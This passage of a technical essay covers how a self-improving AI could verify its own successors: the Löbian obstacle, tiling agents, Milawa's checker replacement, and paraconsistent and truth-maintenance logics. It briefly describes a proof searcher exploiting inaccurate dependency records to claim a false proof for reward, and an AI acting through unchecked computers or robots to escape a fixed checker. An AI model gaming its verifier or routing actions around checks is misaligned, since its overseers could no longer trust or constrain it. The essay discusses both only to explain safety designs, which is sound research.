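Designers can accept a core's consistency on outside evidence. But a self-improving AI also has to approve its own successors, most of which will reason in the same formal system. In October 2004, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, debated whether a Gödel machine could approve such successors.

### The exchange about a faster proof checker

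Yudkowsky raised the problem with the example of a machine making a small change to itself, replacing its proof checker with a faster one. He thought the machine would first have to prove that every statement the new checker accepts is true. A consistent core that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this even about its current checker. If it could, it could also prove that the checker never accepts 0 = 1, and therefore that the core itself is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

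Wei Dai, another subscriber, replied that this was asking too much. A new checker is meant to be faster, not to prove new theorems, so the machine only needs to prove that it accepts exactly the same statements as the old one. That claim compares two programs and does not mention truth, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent the machine from proving it.

Yudkowsky answered that Schmidhuber's target theorem is about expected utility, and doing the same thing faster is an improvement only if it was worth doing. In his example, a machine's problem solver keeps pressing a button that delivers an electric shock, so a rewrite that doubles its speed also doubles the rate of shocks. To prove that a faster checker raises utility, the machine needs the premise that its present checker gives good results, which brings back the assumption about truth. A contributor to a later forum discussion, *AI reflection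 problem*, added that a Gödel machine replaces its whole source code, and that Schmidhuber's paper does not discuss replacing only the checker.

Yudkowsky saw a way to rescue Wei Dai's idea. A designer could split the machine so that most rewrites would have to raise expected utility, but to replace the checker, the machine would have to prove that the new one accepts only what the old one would. Some parts, such as the interface between the checker and the rest of the machine, would have to stay fixed, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying. Yudkowsky thought the split would need new mathematics, and he warned that his informal argument could contain a catastrophic flaw.

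Wei Dai thought the right axioms would make the split unnecessary. Under those axioms, the only way to prove that a new checker raises utility would be to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, since he had never seen a formal system for expected utility that covered the usefulness of a theorem prover. Wei Dai conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not repair errors in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function.

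### A suggester, a verifier and a default

Ten years later, Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, turned the worry into a small formal model. An agent makes an observation o and chooses an action. For every observation it has a default action, which might be to do nothing. A clever program called the suggester, which nobody fully trusts, can propose another action a, but it must supply a proof in a formal system T that

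EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default).

EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observing o. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default. This is close to a Gödel machine with the relaxed target theorem.

If everything T proves is true, the agent's choice is never worse in expectation than the default, however bad the suggester is. This argument is the designers' reason for building the agent, and Fallenstein and Soares asked whether the agent could use it to justify building a successor of the same kind.

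In the model, changing the agent's software is just another action. Suppose action a installs a successor that also has a suggester, a verifier and default actions. The agent can prove the target theorem for a from three premises:

1. The value of a is the average value of what the successor will do, taken over everything it might observe next. The average includes a term for the chance that something breaks the agent before it can act.
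2. If the successor always took its default action, that average would be at least the value of the agent's present default.
3. Whatever the successor observes, the action it takes is at least as good as its own default.

For example, suppose the present default is worth 0.50. After the rewrite, there is a 10% chance of a breakdown, which is worth 0.2. There is a 50% chance of an observation for which the successor's default is worth 0.5, and a 40% chance of one for which it is worth 0.7. If the successor always took its default, the rewrite would be worth 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.28 = 0.55. By the third premise, the rewrite's real value is at least 0.55, so it is better than the present default. The agent can establish this without predicting what the successor's suggester will propose.

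Axioms about the environment can supply the first two premises. For the third, the agent can inspect the successor's code and prove that in every case the successor either takes its default or has accepted a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. If it takes the default, the premise holds automatically. Otherwise the agent needs one more step, in which T′ is the successor's formal system:

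If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.

### Löb's theorem

The agent cannot take this step if T and T′ are the same system, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to systems with enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As before, Prov(P) is the arithmetical statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P. So unless T can prove P itself, it cannot prove that a proof of P in T would be reliable.

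Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves "if Prov(P), then P". Then it also proves "if not P, then not Prov(P)".
2. Let U be T with "not P" as an extra axiom. By step 1, U proves that T does not prove P.
3. U is inconsistent exactly if T proves P, because deriving a contradiction from "not P" is a way of proving P. U can prove this fact too, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency.
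4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, U is therefore inconsistent.
5. By step 3, T proves P.

Let P be the statement that some particular action is at least as good as the default. If T proved that all its theorems of this kind were true, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every such statement. The verifier would then accept any action, including one that erased the agent's software. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, T would be proving that the default is the worst of all possible policies. A sound T can prove that only if it is true, so T normally cannot take the missing step, a limitation known as the Löbian obstacle.

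The obstacle blocks a general argument, but an agent can still approve some rewrites. If it can work out exactly what its successor will do, it can prove the third premise case by case. It can rarely do that for a successor smarter than itself.

In a milder example from Weaver, a machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that A is provable but cannot infer that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. A designer can fix this with a rule that "A is provable" permits whatever A permits. A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, because the machine has to accept in advance every judgement the successor might make.

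The strict version of the Gödel machine faces a further difficulty because it must prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search. It cannot prove that its formal system is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the system is inconsistent and that continuing might, by luck, lead it to install the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any rewrite strictly better. This conclusion seems too strong for a machine with a finite life, which could in principle trace everything its searcher would do before the end, though the tracing would generally take about as much computation as the search.

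### Seven rewrites and then a stop

An agent can take the missing step if its formal system is stronger than its successor's. Let T0 be the set theory ZFC. T1 adds to T0, for every statement, the axiom that the statement is true if T0 proves it. T2 adds the corresponding axioms for T1, and so on. All these systems are consistent if an inaccessible cardinal exists.

An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7's axioms include the claim that T6's theorems are true. That successor can approve one that uses T5, and so on until the seventh rewrite installs an agent that uses T0. Löb's theorem allows this because no system is used to prove that its own theorems are true. But T0 has no axioms about the truth of any system's theorems, so the last agent cannot approve a successor this way.

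Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the rewrites run out. A designer who expects a million rewrites can begin with T1,000,000. The designer could even begin with a system that contains the axioms of every numbered level, and the first rewrite could then drop to any of those levels. The sequence of levels is a countdown like those in Gentzen's consistency proof, which may be very long but always ends.

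An agent can also use up levels without changing its code. In the model, doing nothing leaves an identical agent to make the next decision, and an agent that uses T7 cannot approve another that uses T7. So the chain limits how many decisions in a row can rely on the next agent's judgement. The logic also gets weaker at each step, although the successors are supposed to become more capable. For example, T7 can prove that T6 is consistent, but T6 cannot prove its own consistency.

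### A button that nobody presses

A designer can give T the axiom that T's own theorems are true, since an axiom can refer to the system that contains it. By Löb's theorem, this makes T inconsistent. T could then in principle approve anything, but Fallenstein and Soares show that it can also go wrong through an argument that sounds quite sensible.

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step, it presses the button unless it can prove that the button will get pressed even if it waits. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice again. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since it trusts its proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.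 Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Each decision to wait relies on the next decision, and there is no last decision. If the agent had to press the button by step 100, it could not put it off at step 100, and its earlier decisions to wait would be justified. An agent that lost half its reward with each delay would have no reason to wait.

An agent that uses plain ZFC does press the button. It cannot prove that its later proofs will be reliable, so it finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses by default. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from accepting a bad argument. Any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Some have brought it back, including one that replaced proofs with probabilities.

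### Vouching for a successor within limits

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to Weaver, they constructed two infinite series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

One of their techniques is called parametric polymorphism. In a simple version, every agent uses the same formal system, which has an extra symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. For each statement φ(κ), the system has an axiom:

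If κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

An agent acts only if it can prove that the results will be acceptable for the next κ steps. Suppose it is considering an identical successor that will take over after one step. The successor will act only if it can prove that the following κ steps are acceptable. From that proof the agent can infer that the first κ − 1 of those steps will be acceptable. Adding the present step gives the κ steps that the agent had to prove acceptable.

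The system is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, and if all the theorems are true for one value of κ, the axioms are true for the next. An outsider can therefore conclude that the results will be acceptable forever, but the agent can prove only that they will be acceptable for κ steps. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, since that would prove its own system consistent. The method suits goals such as avoiding disaster in the next κ steps, but not goals such as getting a button pressed eventually.

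In 2013, Benja Fallenstein found another remedy, an infinite sequence of sound systems S1, S2, S3, ... in which each system proves that the next one's Π₁ theorems are true. A Π₁ statement says that something a finite calculation could detect never happens. If the environment is computable, "the AI never destroys the world" can be a statement of this kind. An agent using one system can approve a successor that uses the next, and because the sequence never ends, it can keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

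Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of rewards into this form. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three steps, all later rewards together can add at most 1/8. If a proposed action has earned a weighted total of 0.5 by then and the default would have earned 0.7, the action can reach at most 0.625, so a finite calculation shows that it is worse. Whenever an action is worse than the default, some finite calculation of this kind will show it. So "the action is at least as good as the default" means that no such calculation exists, which is a Π₁ statement.

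This remedy requires a goal that gives less weight to the distant future, and it works in only one direction. S1 proves that S2 is consistent. If S2 could also prove S1 consistent, it could conclude that S1's Π₁ theorems are true, including the theorem that S2 is consistent. S2 would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So an agent that uses S2 cannot use the same argument to justify returning to S1, even if the upgrade was a mistake.

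### Weaver's permission to act on assertible statements

Weaver's remedy changes what permits an agent to act. His systems can already prove that all their own theorems are assertible, and he adds the *box rule*, under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. The machine with the assistant can then act as soon as it learns that A is provable. Unlike the simpler rule about provability, the box rule also covers cases in which the machine has proved only that A is either true or provable.

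The box rule is safe if the axioms about numbers are true. Weaver proves that no false arithmetical statement is then a theorem or provably assertible. Consistency alone does not make the rule safe. PA*, which has the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, never proves 0 = 1, but Weaver's enlarged version of it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every statement is then assertible, so the box rule allows the agent to do anything. A false axiom is therefore far more dangerous with the box rule than without it.

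For successors that act for themselves, Weaver adds an infinite list of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly one greater than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes success assertible through κ₁ layers (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second agent must prove the same with κ₂ layers. Relying on the second agent's proof adds one layer, which gives the first agent the κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ layers it needs.

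No ordinary whole numbers fit the entire list, because a countdown by ones has to end. But every finite part of it fits some ordinary whole numbers, so the list does not introduce a contradiction. Weaver admits that the construction is non-standard and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. The agent also proves less than its designer would want, because it proves only that success is assertible some unspecified number of times over, not that it will succeed. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

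Weaver also suggests a much simpler arrangement in which the successor is allowed to look for proofs but not to act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it is allowed to change.

### How Milawa replaces its checker

The theorem prover Milawa already replaces its own proof checker in much the way that Wei Dai proposed. Jared Davis developed it for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) describe how it works and how they verified it.

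Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in the smallest possible steps. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", for instance, a proof has to introduce "not A or A" and then combine the two lines by a rule called cut. Longer arguments soon become enormous. A command called *switch* installs a different checker, but only after the user has proved a statement called the fidelity claim, which is roughly:

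If the new checker accepts a proof of some formula, then there is a proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts.

The current checker has to accept the proof of this claim. Davis's second checker accepts 26 new rules, including one that turns "A or B" into "B or A" in a single step. The proof of its fidelity took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of disk space. This checker allowed shorter proofs, which let Davis verify a third, and he continued until he had eleven. The eleventh is in effect a full theorem prover that can carry out a series of proof strategies as one step.

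Davis and Myreen compared several levels by constructing a proof of the same moderately difficult theorem at each one:

| Checker | Size of the proof (millions of memory cells) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Construction failed after using more than 25 GB | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8 hours 44 minutes |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

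The level 11 proof is about 1/300 the size of the level 2 proof. In *Milawa*, Moore explains that for every theorem the final prover accepts, there is a proof that the trusted checker would accept given enough time and memory, but nobody has to generate that proof.

*Milawa*, a page in the documentation of the related prover ACL2, describes the result as a chain of trust that leads back to the first checker. Milawa cannot by itself justify trust in that checker. In his dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, Davis relied on ordinary mathematical review to establish that the first checker was sound and its logic consistent. Later, he and Magnus Myreen used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel implements the logic correctly. That proof covers the machine code that runs the kernel, but not the small C program that starts it or the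 processor.

### Why Milawa avoids the obstacle

The fidelity claim is that the original checker could have proved anything the new checker accepts. The claim does not require what the new checker accepts to be true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. It can hold even in an inconsistent logic, where every formula has a proof. A proof of fidelity therefore gives no reason to believe the logic is consistent, but it does show that the new checker accepts no false theorems that the old one could not already prove.

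Milawa also never has to prove that a switch is beneficial, because Davis built in the rule that a faithful checker may replace the present one instead of having the program derive it from a goal. This is close to the design Yudkowsky sketched in 2004, which had a separate test for new checkers and a fixed program around them, and which he had expected to need new mathematics. Milawa's first checker is an ordinary function that the logic can describe, and Davis and Myreen say their main early concern was whether the fidelity proofs would be small enough to construct and check.

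Switching checkers can help Milawa find proofs faster, but it can never add a theorem, so Milawa cannot adopt a stronger logic or a new axiom about the world this way. The fidelity claim also doesn't ensure that a switch is useful. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy it, and Davis and Myreen describe installing one as perfectly safe but not useful. A self-improving AI would need some other basis for choosing between faithful checkers, such as measurements of speed. Those measurements could be wrong without letting in a false theorem, though a bad choice might leave the AI unable to approve anything.

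### Whether a fixed checker is enough

A designer could have people inspect one small checker, and never replace it or let the AI change it. The AI could still improve its proof searcher and problem solver.

Milawa shows how much this might slow proof checking, because its first checker could not handle a moderately difficult theorem. But that checker is an extreme case. Davis and Myreen note that proofs in richer logics are likely to be much shorter, and that some provers discard intermediate steps, while Milawa has to keep the complete proof. A designer who never intends to replace the checker can choose a richer logic at the start.

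Keeping the checker fixed avoids the Löbian obstacle only if the target theorem does not depend on what the checker will approve later. The sorting program's target theorem meets this condition because it only compares two routines. A fixed checker could approve a million such changes in turn without the core having to prove anything about its own future decisions. If the checker's axioms are true and its code is correct, the last routine will still sort correctly.

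The Gödel machine's target theorem covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, including every rewrite that the checker will later approve. To show in general that those rewrites will be good, the machine has to show that what the checker accepts is true. Keeping the same checker does not remove this obstacle, which arises even when the successor is identical. Yudkowsky assumed in his sketch of a split machine that its checker would accept only correct theorems when judging other rewrites, and added, "I'm not sure you can get away with this".

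A designer could extend Milawa's approach from checkers to agents. A built-in rule could allow the AI to create any successor whose every action has to pass the same fixed checker. The AI could verify from the successor's code that it meets this condition, without proving that the checker is right. The designers would still have to decide whether actions that pass are good enough, based on their confidence in the axioms. This seems the most practical answer to the Löbian obstacle, but the rule has to identify every successor and everything that counts as an action. An AI might write a program for another company's computers or build a robot, and neither would have to go through the checker unless the rule covered it. Fallenstein and Soares expected that a self-improving AI might eventually spread itself over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. The rule would be much harder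 to write for such a system.

Yudkowsky was not satisfied with a built-in test for new checkers. He wanted an AI that could consider, for example, whether classical mathematics is better than intuitionistic mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. A fixed checker prevents an AI from acting on good arguments for new axioms, but it also protects the AI from bad ones. For safety, being unable to correct an existing mistake is more serious than being unable to add an axiom. Wei Dai's version of the test requires the new checker to accept exactly what the old one does, which would rule out fixing a bug that lets false theorems through. Milawa's version would allow the fix, because the new checker may accept less, but someone would still have to discover which proofs it should reject.

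## Cores that tolerate contradictions

A fixed checker protects a core from bad changes to its logic, but not from a contradiction that is already in the axioms or enters through a memory reading. Some logicians and AI researchers have therefore looked for ways to reason safely from contradictory premises. Paraconsistent logics change the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer makes every statement provable. Other methods keep classical logic and restrict which premises a proof may combine.

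The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that scientists have long worked with theories that contradict themselves. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which required them to radiate. Physicists did not infer from this contradiction that every claim about electrons was true.

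### Priest's Logic of Paradox

Classical logic gives each statement one of two values, true or false. The Logic of Paradox (LP), which the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979, adds a third value for statements that are both true and false. "Not" and "or" then work as follows:

| P | Not P | P or Q, if Q is true | P or Q, if Q is both | P or Q, if Q is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true | true |
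| both | both | true | both | both |
| false | true | true | both | false |

A statement with the value "both" still counts as true. An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is true or "both" whenever every premise is.

The four-line derivation of explosion went from P to "P or Q", then used not-P to reach Q. That last step, disjunctive syllogism, is invalid in LP. If P is both true and false and Q is only false, then not-P and "P or Q" are each both true and false, so the premises of the step hold but its conclusion fails. The philosopher David Lewis notes in *Logic For Equivocators* that explosion itself fails in the same case.

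Priest believes that some contradictions are true, but a designer can use LP without agreeing. The designer can treat the values as a record of the reasoner's commitments, so that "both" means only that the core's premises support P and also its negation.

A drawback of LP is that elimination of cases, or disjunctive syllogism, is no longer valid in general. If the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and they are not in the kitchen, an LP core cannot conclude that they are in the car. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A then B" to B, fails too, because the ordinary conditional means "not-A or B", which makes modus ponens a form of disjunctive syllogism. When A is both true and false and B is only false, "if A then B" is both true and false, so the rule leads from acceptable premises to a false conclusion.

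In the example of the flipped memory bit, LP would block the last step, which derived an arbitrary statement Q. It would also block the deduction that bit 7 still held 0, because that deduction uses modus ponens to apply a general axiom about memory. An LP core would avoid the contradiction mainly because it could not deduce much about its own memory.

### A loop that may have stopped early

The same problem affects simple proofs about programs. Suppose a program adds up a list of n numbers. It starts with a total of 0 and a counter i at 0. As long as i < n, it adds the next number to the total and raises i by one. To prove the program correct, we first show that after every pass the total is the sum of the first i numbers, and i is either less than n or equal to n. Once the loop has stopped, the proof continues:

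1. i < n or i = n. (true after every pass)
2. Not i < n. (otherwise the loop would have continued)
3. i = n. (from lines 1 and 2, by disjunctive syllogism)
4. The total is the sum of all n numbers. (from line 3)

In LP, line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 2 and the loop stops at i = 2 with a total of 11, when the right answer is 13. If "2 < 3" were both true and false, lines 1 and 2 would hold and line 3 would be false. In fact 2 < 3 is only true, but LP by itself cannot rule out that it is also false. Proofs about loops constantly use the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, so an LP core could not prove the sorting program's target theorem in the usual way.

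One repair is to add a second kind of conditional that does support modus ponens. Relevant logics, which require a connection between the premises of an inference and its conclusion, have such a conditional. A designer could use it to write the axiom "if i is at most n and not less than n, then i = n", and the loop proof would then work. But the designer would have to rewrite the axioms of arithmetic with the new conditional, and some classical proofs would fail. Harvey Friedman and Robert Meyer showed in 1992 that a standard relevant version of Peano arithmetic lacks some theorems of classical Peano arithmetic.

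### Contradictions that spread through arithmetic

Blocking explosion does not help if the core derives 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0 = x, so all numbers are equal. The core can then replace 2 with V₁ and 1 with V₀ in the true statement 2 > 1 to get V₁ > V₀, which is the Gödel machine's target theorem, for any rewrite. The derivation uses only multiplication and replacing equals with equals, and LP permits both.

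Several of the contradictions described earlier were of this kind. The bug in Rocq produced a number equal to its own successor, and the one Irving found in Lean made two different numbers equal. Even the flipped bit could produce 0 = 1 if the axioms treat a bit's content as a number, because that content would equal both the deduced value and the observed value. A designer who wants a paraconsistent logic to provide protection therefore has to write the axioms so that conflicting readings do not lead to equations between different numbers.

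Meyer's relevant arithmetic offers some reassurance, because he proved by elementary means, with a finite model, that it never yields 0 = 1. This is close to what Hilbert wanted for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel's theorem does not forbid it, because Meyer's proof does not settle whether the system contains some other contradiction. The proof covers only the axioms of arithmetic, so it would not extend to axioms about hardware or to new readings.

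Paraconsistency alone does not remove the Löbian obstacle, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an arithmetic that is allowed to be inconsistent may prove its own Gödel sentence. Löb's theorem has a direct proof that uses no negation, only modus ponens and other standard rules for "if". A core whose conditional obeys those rules can therefore prove everything if it assumes that its own proofs are reliable.

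### Classical logic until a contradiction appears

Most paraconsistent logicians accept classical reasoning wherever the premises are consistent, and some have built logics that use it in those cases. In the *logics of formal inconsistency*, which began with Newton da Costa's work in Brazil, the symbol ∘ marks a statement as consistent. P and not-P do not imply every statement by themselves, but they do when ∘P is added as a premise.

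The mark restores elimination of cases. Suppose a core has "P or Q", not-P and ∘P. If P holds, it contradicts not-P, and the mark lets the core derive Q from that contradiction. The other case is Q itself, so Q follows either way. The loop proof works again once the core has ∘(i < n).

If the designer supplies ∘(i < n) as an axiom and it is wrong, explosion returns. If it remains an assumption, the core has proved only that the program is correct provided "i < n" is consistent. The designer still needs a guarantee of consistency, though for individual statements rather than the whole core. Marking statements of pure arithmetic as consistent and leaving memory readings unmarked would be a reasonable compromise, since the evidence for arithmetic is much better.

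Adaptive logics, which the Belgian logician Diderik Batens pioneered, treat every statement as consistent until a contradiction turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with five premises in letters, which could stand for these statements:

- The backup is not damaged.
- The backup is damaged, or it can restore the system.
- The disk has reported an error.
- If the disk has reported an error, it has failed.
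- If the disk has failed, the backup is damaged.

The core infers from the first two premises that the backup can restore the system. It then infers from the other three that the backup is damaged, which contradicts the first premise. The core withdraws its first inference because that inference relied on there being no such contradiction.

If the premises are consistent, an adaptive logic eventually yields everything that classical logic does, including the loop proof. But in general, a finite check can show only that a conclusion stands so far, not that later reasoning will never defeat it. The Gödel machine acts as soon as *check()* finds a target theorem, so with an adaptive logic it might rewrite its software and later withdraw the theorem that justified the rewrite.

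### Belnap's computer with several informants

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap designed a four-valued logic for a computer that answers questions from data supplied by several sources. The value of a statement records whether the sources have reported it as true, false, both or neither. Suppose one sensor reports that a valve is open, another reports that it is closed, and no source reports on the pump. "The valve is open" then has the value both, and "the pump is running" has the value neither. If a user asks about the pump, the computer answers that it has no data. With classical logic, it could use the contradiction about the valve to derive both that the pump is running and that it isn't.

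Shapiro (1987), in *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, explains that a reasoning system needs the fourth value because, while it is still learning, it can't reasonably treat whatever it does not contain as false, as most databases do. He writes that "both" can mean that two informants disagree, one informant has changed his mind, the situation has changed, or somebody has made a typing error. Unless the statement is true in one context and false in another, someone needs to resolve the contradiction. Until then, the logic keeps the contradiction from affecting unrelated conclusions.

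Disjunctive syllogism fails in Belnap's logic, as it does in LP (*Summary of Graham Priest, An Introduction to Non-Classical Logic*, 2018). "P or not P" also fails, because it is neither true nor false when P is neither. Belnap's logic is therefore even less suited than LP to proofs about programs, though a core could use it to store sensor reports.

In *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, Slater (2007) quotes the computer scientist Arnon Avron's practical argument for logics that tolerate contradictions. Avron argues that even if people want to restore consistency, doing so reliably takes time, and the knowledge base has to keep working meanwhile. This argument is persuasive for a database that must answer questions all day, but less so for a core that approves rewrites, because most rewrites can wait.

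### Tracing a conflict to its premises

A truth maintenance system records which premises each conclusion rests on, so that a program can withdraw a conclusion that loses its support. Jon Doyle described the first general one in his 1978 master's thesis at MIT. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) surveys Johan de Kleer's 1986 version, which labels each conclusion with the sets of premises that are enough to derive it.

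The flipped bit shows how this works. Take five premises:

- A: Bit 7 held 0 at the start.
- B: A bit keeps its value until an instruction writes to it.
- C: No instruction has written to bit 7.
- D: The latest reading, which gave 1 for bit 7, is accurate.
- E: The new proof searcher needs fewer steps than the old one.

| Conclusion | Premises in its label |
|---|---|
| Bit 7 holds 0 | A, B, C |
| Bit 7 holds 1 | D |
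| Contradiction | A, B, C, D |
| Installing the new searcher is better | B, E |
| Erasing the software is better | A, B, C, D |

The last conclusion follows from the contradiction by explosion. De Kleer's system deletes from every other label any set of assumptions that includes a contradictory set, so this conclusion loses its only support. The conclusion about the new searcher stays. The logic is still classical, and the loop proof still works.

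Withdrawing any one of A, B, C or D would remove the contradiction, but the labels do not show which to withdraw. If a memory test finds that a stray particle flipped the bit, the core withdraws B. "Bit 7 holds 0" then loses its support, as does the conclusion about the new searcher, which assumed that memory keeps its contents. The core could add a weaker premise, such as that bits protected by error correction keep their values, and try to derive that conclusion again. If it has already installed the new searcher, it can at least detect that it relied on a false premise to do so.

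McAllester's account separates premises from *constraints*, which cannot be withdrawn. If the constraints contradict each other, the contradiction depends on the empty set of premises. That set is a subset of every set, so the system would delete every label and the core could not approve anything. This is a safe way to fail for self-modification, but someone outside would have to repair the core.

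The labels can also become very large. If a conclusion takes 30 steps, and either of two premises can support each step, there are 2^30 sets of premises, or about a billion. A faster method handles one set of premises at a time but misses some consequences. Given "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q", it does not find Q. These systems also work with statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", while the target theorem for a sorting routine concerns every possible list, so a core would need to add labels to a full theorem prover.

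A searcher that earns rewards for proofs might exploit an inaccurate record of what each step depends on. Suppose premises A to D conflict, but the core has not yet derived the conflict. The searcher assumes that the target theorem is false, joins this assumption to A with "and", and then splits A off again. This copy of A appears to depend on the assumption. If the searcher derives the contradiction using the copy in place of the original A, the contradiction appears to depend on the assumption too. The searcher can then reject the assumption and claim to have proved the target theorem from premises A to D, which the record does not yet list as contradictory.

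João Martins and Stuart Shapiro designed a logic that prevents this. As Shapiro describes it, a statement that joins results from different hypotheses gets a tag that forbids splitting it. The record then lists every hypothesis that a derivation used and no others. In his example of Russell's paradox, the system derives that the hypothesis "Russell's set exists" contradicts itself, and then no longer combines it with any other hypothesis. A core that held Frege's Basic Law V as a hypothesis could have isolated it in the same way. After a contradiction, removing any hypothesis it rests on makes the rest "not known to be inconsistent" again, which is the strongest status any such system can give them.

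### Contexts that need be consistent only within themselves

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a formal language. His team gave up trying to keep the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, which they called microtheories. A microtheory about the real world can contain "there are no vampires", while one about Bram Stoker's novel contains "Dracula is a vampire". Each microtheory has to be consistent only with itself and with any more general ones it inherits statements from. Classical logic is safe as long as no proof draws on both the real-world microtheory and the one about the novel.

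People seem to do something similar. *Logic for Equivocators* gives an example from Lewis's own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not notice the conflict because he never used all three beliefs at once.

This is very different from a single reasoning core. The AI researcher Push Singh quotes Allen Newell's 1962 ideal of a problem solver "having a single context and taking it with him wherever he goes". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert found that ordinary seeing, grasping and talking involved too many tasks for such a solver.

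Contexts help less when a decision depends on several of them. If a designer kept the axioms about the processor in one context and the axioms about the environment in another, a proof of a Gödel machine's target theorem would have to combine conclusions from both, because the theorem concerns both how the new code will run and what reward it will earn. Logicians have studied this problem for theories like Bohr's, using a method called "chunk and permeate" that lets only specified conclusions pass between consistent pieces. The designer would have to choose those conclusions well, because a contradiction can still do damage in any piece that receives both of the conflicting statements.

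### Minsky's case against demanding consistency

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky wrote that he did not believe consistency was necessary, or even desirable, in a developing intelligent system. He argued that no person is completely consistent, and that what matters is how a thinker handles conflict, learns from mistakes and avoids suspected inconsistencies. He described a famous mathematician who, when warned that one more logical step would lead his proof into a paradox, replied that he would not take that step.

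Minsky's main complaint was that logic gives no way to tell a system which conclusions not to draw, because adding an axiom can only add theorems. If "near" is transitive, everything is near everything else. Bar-Hillel had made the same point about McCarthy's "at". Minsky wanted a system to be able to stop after, say, three uses of the rule unless it had a good reason to continue, but the strict separation of axioms from rules of inference didn't allow such advice. He also pointed out that people crossing a road cannot prove that no car is coming, so they have to rely on looking both ways and seeing none.

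The road example is a strong argument against requiring proof for everyday actions. The argument from human inconsistency is weaker when applied to a core. The mathematician recognised the dangerous step and did not want to take it, whereas a program that searches for any acceptable proof will take it if the rules allow. Adaptive logics and truth maintenance withdraw conclusions when new premises arrive, so they answer part of the complaint. Minsky later softened his view, writing in *Logical vs. Analogical* that consistency and provability would ultimately be a proper concern, but that AI was still too immature for it.

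### Goertzel and Yudkowsky on inconsistency

In the 2004 discussion of the Gödel machine, Goertzel argued that we could expect more improvements from an inconsistent or paraconsistent AI because chance or contact with the outside world could drive it into states of mind that nobody could predict from its initial axioms.

Yudkowsky also wanted paraconsistency, but for safety. He thought human reasoning was paraconsistent because people care about relevance. If 2 + 2 were 5, it would not seem to follow that Gertrude Stein was Queen of England. But he thought a contradiction should always indicate a mistake, and he could think of no situation in which a sane AI ought to believe both P and not-P.

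Yudkowsky's position is the better one for a core. The benefit Goertzel described comes from contact with the world, which a consistent system can also have. The Gödel machine, for example, gets new premises from its inputs.

Goertzel later specified more exactly how conflicting evidence affects a conclusion. His 2020 paper *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* starts from four truth values like Belnap's, which he calls p-bits. Averaging them over many situations gives a statement a strength, which reflects how far the evidence favours it, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence there is. Conflicting evidence then lowers a conclusion's strength, much as it would lower a probability.

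### A rewrite that is both better and not better

Suppose the sorting program has to decide whether to replace bubble sort with merge sort for lists of eight items. Bubble sort makes 28 comparisons on such a list, and merge sort makes at most 17. From the premise that running time depends only on the number of comparisons, the core proves that the rewrite is better. It also times both routines, finds that bubble sort is faster, and proves that the rewrite is not better.

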